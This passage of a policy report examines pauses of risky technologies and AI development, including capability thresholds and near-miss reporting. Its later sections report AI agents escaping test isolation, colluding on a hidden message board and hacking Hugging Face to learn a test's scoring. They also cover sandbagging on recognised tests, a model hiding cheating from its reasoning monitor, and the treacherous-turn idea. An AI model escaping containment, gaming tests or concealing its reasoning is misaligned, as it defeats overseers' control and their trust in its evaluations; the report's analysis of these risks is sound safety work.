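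Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. Observing it was easy because the field was small and an experiment postponed in 1974 was still worth doing in 1975. But the Soviet Union was then starting a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The pause relied on a promise among scientists who publish their work, so it provided no way to detect or prevent such a programme. The organisers of Asilomar also kept weapons off the agenda.

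Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Some scientists make viruses more dangerous to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, and others think an accident with these viruses could start one. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and influenza samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for some of this work. The National Institutes of Health halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half resume.

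The pause's definition of covered research caused most of the trouble. It included experiments that officials could "reasonably" expect to make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, so officials had to predict results that the experiments were meant to discover. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project involving bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to NIH, the viruses in that project were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, but critics still dispute the decision. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing the riskiest proposals. That process examined only a handful of projects in its first several years.

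In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order ended funding in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, which they had 120 days to do. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, a much stronger penalty than the 2014 pause carried. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including studies of tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. The deadline passed in September without a new policy, so scientists whose work had stopped could not tell what would allow it to restart.

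Mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create them without compelling evidence of safety. They thought creating them would take at least a decade, and asked funders to refuse such projects. Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. By the end of 2025, no treaty or national law dealt specifically with mirror bacteria.

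This may be the easiest of the three halts to justify. No patient or company depends on mirror bacteria, and the 38 scientists wanted to continue research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. The remaining dispute is over where research should stop. A mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins would help drug researchers produce these molecules, but it would also bring them closer to making a living mirror cell.

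### The cost of closing Japan's reactors

Halting a technology costs far more when people already rely on it. After the Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns in 2011, Japan's other reactors closed one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two operated for about a year after that, but no reactor restarted under the new safety rules until August 2015. Electricity companies burned more imported fuel and raised their prices by as much as 38% in some regions.

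The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2021) studied how the higher electricity prices affected people's health. Regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so prices rose by different amounts. The economists estimated how much less electricity people used as prices rose. They also found that deaths in very cold weather increased more where prices had risen more, presumably because people heated their homes less.

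In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the total would be:

1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths

For comparison, they cited 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 deaths from radiation. The claim that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the result beyond the cities studied.

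The government also urged people to save electricity, and Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths too, especially on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. It is difficult to separate the effects of the campaigns from those of higher prices. The price study also leaves out deaths from the extra pollution, which would make the closures look worse, and any accident they prevented, which would make them look better. If there was a 5% chance of another accident in those years, it would have had to kill about 92,000 people (4,600 ÷ 0.05) for the closures to prevent more deaths than they caused. But the government could have avoided some of the deaths by subsidising winter heating, or by keeping only the most exposed reactors shut.

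### Proposals to ban or slow AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement defines superintelligence and sets conditions for lifting the ban, but does not specify how violations would be detected or punished.

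A month later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft international agreement that supplies both. The United States and China would lead it. Countries would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022, and would monitor training above 10^22. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, so a smaller group could not easily break the limit in secret. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for violations, and penalties could escalate from sanctions to sabotage or military force.

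On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a milder proposal, "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They wanted governments to have these tools available for later use, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count in which the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's. Both companies endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it understated the danger, and objected that better security would be useless against AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves.

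In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and finally governments to seek an agreement with China. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now be very useful.

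In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. One would require companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, a more limited measure than California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement. The wait would be about 60–90 days, and a regulator could extend it (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Authorities could also block the training or release of a model that lacked safeguards to match its abilities. Amodei still described a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

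### Objections and replies

Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so a ban on it has to restrict something else, such as the number of calculations used in training, as MIRI proposes. But training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years 10^24 calculations would achieve what now takes nearly 10^25. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient methods and let officials lower the limit. That would keep the definition of what is banned up to date, but governments would have to police research as well as hardware. Amodei's waiting period doesn't require measuring intelligence, but someone must still decide whether a project makes future models more capable or only safer, and much research does both.

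Enforcement is harder still. Millions of chips are already in use, published model weights cannot be recalled, and the threat of force could start a war. MIRI can point out, however, that very few companies make advanced AI chips and that large data centres are hard to hide, which makes AI easier to monitor than a small biology laboratory. Amodei relies instead on embedded evaluators, who could find out whether a company kept its promises but could not punish it for breaking them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in without giving them all the access they promised.

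The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went on.

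One argument for a coordinated halt is that a company that expected the race to destroy it along with everyone else would have good reason to stop if it could be sure its rivals had stopped. Verification may therefore matter more than persuasion. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and governments have shown little interest in a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the idea and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does want to limit China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation. The limits might give American companies room to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Amodei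 has not made clear whether he would support a pause that included everyone, and thezvi has pressed him to answer.

Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Supporters of a ban reply that existing models would stay in use, so nobody would lose a service they rely on, whereas Japanese households did. This is a good reply to the fear of disruption, but a weaker one to the loss of future cures, because a patient who dies during a two-year delay is no better off for the cure not having existed yet. The harm from a halt depends on how long it lasts and whether researchers can still use today's models to look for treatments, so a ban with no realistic condition for lifting it could do the most harm.

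### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026, which gives some evidence of how a halt works in practice.

| Company and date | What triggered it | What stopped | How long | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Training tasks that rewarded cheating, and flaws in the software running them | All changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month | New specifications and a fresh check of every repaired task |
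| OpenAI, July–August | The Hugging Face attack, then signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence about the models' behaviour |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests | Some hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, and stronger isolation |
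| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after AI agents tried to break out |
| Anthropic, from November | Concern about theft of its models and about their behaviour | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic |

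No public incident preceded Anthropic's spring freeze. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using, and returned the flawed ones to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. This was the best designed of the pauses because it was clear what had to stop and what conditions had to be met before restarting, though Anthropic admits that flawed tasks still got through afterwards.

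OpenAI's first pause delayed research and added to its computing needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If the monitoring flags a serious breach and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August under stricter security rules, while some smaller experiments were still on hold at the beginning of September.

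Just over three weeks after that restart, another model reached the internet. The safeguards that OpenAI had considered good enough for its largest run had not caught the configuration error. During the second pause, the company told AI agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October. The 11-day pause was useful because the company used it to look for failures, but it chose both the test and the standard for passing it. It also announced the resumption three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately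 found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and had not verified that the company had fixed them.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By that measure, a two-week pause could be long enough. The company pauses were weak because nobody outside the companies could insist on longer ones.

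They were weak on detection and penalties too. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or could confirm when the work starts. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. California's lawsuit against OpenAI likewise rests partly on claims that the company misled people about safety. A company might therefore be penalized for lying about a pause, but not for restarting too soon.

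Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether companies should decide these matters, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that holds everyone in place. Amodei's concern may still be sincere, but the possible gain is a reason for someone else to set the conditions. Amodei now wants the law to set them.

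At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was still delaying pretraining. It was also withholding some newer models from general release until it could better detect misuse. In addition, it was testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Smaller research projects continued, and staff could still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days if they had found it safe to use internally. Anthropic has promised to postpone pretraining again if its safeguards are not ready in January. It has begun admitting outside evaluators, who could check that decision if the company gives them enough access and lets them publish their findings.

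## Acting on warning signs: capability thresholds and near misses

Most company pauses in 2026 began after something had gone wrong, and each company then chose its own terms for restarting. Companies and governments can instead agree in advance which signs of danger to look for and what to do when one appears. Useful work can then continue until a sign appears, and the rules can take effect before anyone is hurt. The signs may come from tests of what a model can do or from near misses.

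### An if-then commitment, step by step

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a specified dangerous ability must delay its work until specified safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser to someone making a chemical or biological weapon.

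The developer first defines a capability threshold, the ability that triggers the commitment. In the example, a model with extensive knowledge of biology crosses the threshold only if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

The developer then needs a test. Ideally, researchers would give people with no expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model, but nobody could run that experiment safely. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, so most developers just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Because these questions are easier than the real task, a model that answers them badly is probably not dangerous,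 but one that answers them well may not be dangerous either.

If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may release it only if safeguards reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A separate team can test the safeguards against misuse by trying to get the advice.

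A developer without these safeguards should neither release the model nor store it. In practice, it has to stop before the model crosses the threshold, because afterwards it would already be holding something it could not protect. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest the dangerous ability is near. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary Chinese framework that creates such a buffer with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

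The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. If an ability grows by doubling:

warning level = danger level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If an ability doubles every four months and safeguards take eight months to put in place, the warning level is a quarter of the danger level. If the ability doubles every two months, the warning level is a sixteenth of the danger level. Few dangerous abilities can be measured this neatly, so developers mostly set their buffers by judgment.

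People who disagree about whether and when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment to require safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. Someone who expects such models next year expects the safeguards to take effect then, but even someone who thinks they will never arrive can agree, expecting to pay only for some tests.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

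OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains several commitments of this kind. It covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the harm would also be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the framework focuses on failures that regulation after the fact handles badly. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

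A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. On 1 September, it declared Astra its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release. AFP reported that the release began two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

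The threshold changed OpenAI's behavior. The company acted on suspicion instead of waiting for proof, as Karnofsky's buffer requires, and it told the public within a day. But some development continued throughout, and OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days before it formally called Astra Critical. OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards it needed and whether they were good enough. Its leaders can also reject the safety group's advice, although a board committee oversees them.

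It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten would probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

OpenAI has other defences for this reason, including software that looks for misuse across several conversations. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that nobody could tell what level of assurance against misuse would be enough.

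By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the text dated from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching the highest levels it described. OpenAI had good reason to update it, since the July attack had exposed dangers in training that the company had not monitored closely enough. But a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to restrict it will struggle to show that the new version is not simply more convenient.

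### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched capability levels with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

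Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported to find out also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to stop indefinitely, on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else to do the same.

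Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument is stronger when there are many developers. In the earlier example of 20 laboratories, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a global accident, the combined risk falls only from 18.2% to 17.4% if one halts. But few companies build frontier models. If there were four, each with the same 1% chance, one company's halt would lower the combined risk from 3.9% to 3.0%, or by about a quarter. The halt would make the world less safe only if it made the other three considerably more dangerous. That could happen, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

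The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It will try to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry if it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

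thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now release a model whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He did give the company credit for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people argued over whether the old pledge had ever been unconditional. One of them thought the text had clearly presented itself that way.

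According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company would no longer be tying itself to the mast. The image fits the critics' case, because Ulysses had his crew tie him up knowing he would later want to get free. A developer will most want to skip a safeguard when competition is strong, so a promise that lapses under competition is missing when people need it most.

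The critics are right about what the pledge was for, and Anthropic is probably right that one company could not have kept it for long. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate. The old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and the company put its stricter protections into effect in May 2025. Anthropic revised the new policy, Version 3.0, three times in the three months after it took effect.

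### Where thresholds break

A test can't measure the full ability of a model that gets everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so its score shows only the minimum it can do. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. For both reasons, the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model on well-protected software. This work takes time, and the next model may get everything right on the new test too.

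OpenAI's leaders have suggested basing capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that came next

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity can keep falling long after a model has passed every examination, but it is a poor guide to which dangerous things the model can do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the improvement from letting a model reason in steps. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because those figures come from its internal code.

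Frontier models have also deliberately done worse on tests they recognised, according to research that Mehta cites, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework recommends either finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or assuming that the model has the greatest ability it could plausibly be hiding.

The same problem affects tests of behaviour. After the July attack, OpenAI set up difficult tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra attempted it in none. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, but the result is very weak evidence of that if Astra recognised that it was being tested.

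A company can also move a threshold or leave it vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject does not fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing, and some policies had become weaker without a clear explanation. The scores cover policies written in 2025 or earlier, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

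False alarms are unavoidable when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones:

true alarms = 0.9 × 20 = 18

false alarms = 0.1 × 980 = 98

Only about one alarm in six is true. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example, developers should still stop for every alarm, because the expected loss from going ahead is about 155 and the expected benefit is about 25. But people who have had five false alarms may ignore the sixth. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people where the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings had been one standard deviation higher. OpenAI expects its safeguards for Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, which will give those people a reason to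 look for a less cautious model.

Mehta would rely less on a single line and tighten the rules gradually as a model becomes more dangerous. One of the proposed measures is:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the effective computing used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act, and *R* is how many other systems it can reach, with *A* and *R* between 0 and 1. A model with *C* = 100, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 scores 40. If its developer isolates it so that *R* is 0.01, the score falls to 0.8, but it returns to 40 if the isolation fails. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models. Without that minimum, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been scored as almost harmless until they escaped.

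### How close a reactor came to disaster

Capability tests estimate what might go wrong, while a near miss shows which safeguards have actually failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied near misses since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Reactor owners must report equipment failures and other unplanned events. NRC analysts put the serious ones into a model of the plant and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed.

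The reactor in the earlier example had generators that fail with a probability of 0.01 when the grid goes down, and a backup that then fails with a probability of 0.02. If a storm cuts off the grid and the generators start normally, the probability of core damage was:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

If the generators also fail and only the backup saves the reactor, the probability of damage is 1 in 50. Neither event damages anything, but the second was a hundred times more likely to. Analysts can also assess a fault that no event exposed. If the generators had been broken for a month without anyone noticing, the fault would add about 1 in 12,000 to the probability of damage.

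The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor if the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The first study of precursors, published in 1982, found 169 between 1969 and 1979. Only one, Three Mile Island, had ended with a badly damaged core. Analysts used all 169 to estimate a rate of between 1.7 and 4.5 such accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times the rate in a leading theoretical study from 1975. The nuclear industry thought the new estimate was much too high, and analysts have since improved the method. But near misses let them check the theory without waiting for more meltdowns.

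Acting on one of those precursors could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned in writing that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake with worse results. The company had not sent its customers new instructions when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and the operators there also cut back the water.

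### Confidential reports from pilots

The aviation industry learned a similar lesson when an airliner hit a hillside near Washington in December 1974. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same hill because of the same confusion over their instructions. That airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA collects the reports and removes the names. The FAA normally does not fine or suspend people for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

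The reports help explain how mistakes happen, but they are a poor measure of how often, because people choose whether to write one. A sudden rise may mean that the danger has grown, or only that people are reporting more honestly. And warnings help only if officials act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come too close 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they had come very close.

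Those near misses could have predicted the collision because they had the same cause, a helicopter route that ran too near the path of landing aircraft. Small accidents don't help predict large ones that have different causes. In 2005 an overfilled tower of fuel led to an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City that killed 15 workers. BP had been counting injuries such as falls, and an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that the company had mistaken a decline in these injuries for evidence that it was controlling the danger of explosions.

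Regulators need to sort AI incidents in the same way. They learn almost nothing about loss of control from a chatbot that invents a refund policy, but much more from an agent that gets out of a test environment, because weak isolation and slow detection would also help a more dangerous model escape.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. Investigators at Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

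Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, the independent evaluator, published a brief investigation on 26 August, which found that the 700 or so attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, while Hugging Face's investigators thought they were looking for the answers. On either account, the agents broke into another company in pursuit of a test result, and no human attacker had told them to.

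OpenAI's account, published the same day, attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards and called it a "warning shot". OpenAI had received no advance warning from its capability thresholds. It first reported that a model might have reached the Critical threshold more than three weeks after the attack, and that model, Astra, had not taken part.

An NRC analyst would ask which safeguards had failed and how reliable the remaining ones were. The barriers between the agents, the barrier to the internet and OpenAI's monitoring had all failed. The agents' narrow aim and an alert victim limited the damage. Nobody can yet estimate a failure rate for either, so nobody can say whether this was a 1 in 50 event or a 1 in 5,000 one.

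OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolation alone to contain them. When it replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers built the system knowing what had happened in July.

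The September escape was a fairer test. The new system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began looking at the alert three minutes later. California alleges that the training run still continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it. Mehta argues that much of AI governance has this weakness, putting far more effort into discovering a danger than into making sure somebody acts on it. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, though a person or a program still has to give the order.

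The state's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. TheWrap reports that some agents allegedly gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If the lawsuit's figures are right, outsiders could study only about a third of the incidents and could not tell whether those were typical of the rest. Pilots send their reports to NASA, but AI companies have had no comparable body to collect incidents from all of them, remove sensitive details and warn the others.

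### Will a warning come first?

Some people expect small AI disasters to come before large ones. They reason that weaker models will attempt harmful things clumsily before stronger ones can do them well, and that with many copies of each model in use, somebody should notice these attempts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this as likely for the misuse of models that a company can withdraw. The July attack fits the pattern, since it was conspicuous, did little damage and led to real changes.

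The number of warnings to expect before a catastrophe depends on how likely each failure is to be catastrophic. If that probability is *q*, the chance that the first *n* failures are all survivable, and so can serve as warnings, is (1 − *q*)^*n*. There is a 92% chance of at least 80 warnings when *q* is 1 in 1,000, but only a 35% chance of at least ten when *q* is 1 in 10.

If the alleged 80 incidents were independent and similar, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 4% of such failures are catastrophic. That is a weak assurance, and it applies only to the models that produced the incidents. A more capable model might have fewer failures but a much higher *q*.

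The main reason to doubt that a warning will come is that a capable system might avoid giving one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak because it can predict that people would otherwise stop it. Such a system would have a clean record despite being dangerous. Attempts to correct bad behaviour could make it harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning cheating but kept doing it.

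Against a system that might be hiding its abilities, developers need barriers that hold even if nobody has noticed a warning sign. The usual reply is that systems will learn to deceive gradually, so people will catch the early, incompetent attempts. Baker's team did catch one such attempt, and the July agents hid themselves badly. But the reply assumes that the ability to detect deception keeps up with the ability to deceive, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI itself has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

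People may also fail to respond to warnings they have noticed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine what commitments they would have written in 2020, and suggests one to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or very nearly, and that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. Sceptics can object that nobody made that promise, and that people in 2020 may have pictured such behaviour in far more powerful systems. They could not make these objections if companies had written down their thresholds at the time.

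Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people rarely act when the only signs of danger are ambiguous. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that leaving is acceptable. An agreed capability threshold could do the same for companies that are watching one another.

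A near miss can make people bolder. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's rockets on several flights before a seal failed on Challenger in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Each safe return had seemed to show that the damage was tolerable. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster only by luck. Participants rated that manager almost as highly as one whose mission had gone well.

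## What frontier AI rules require and what is proposed

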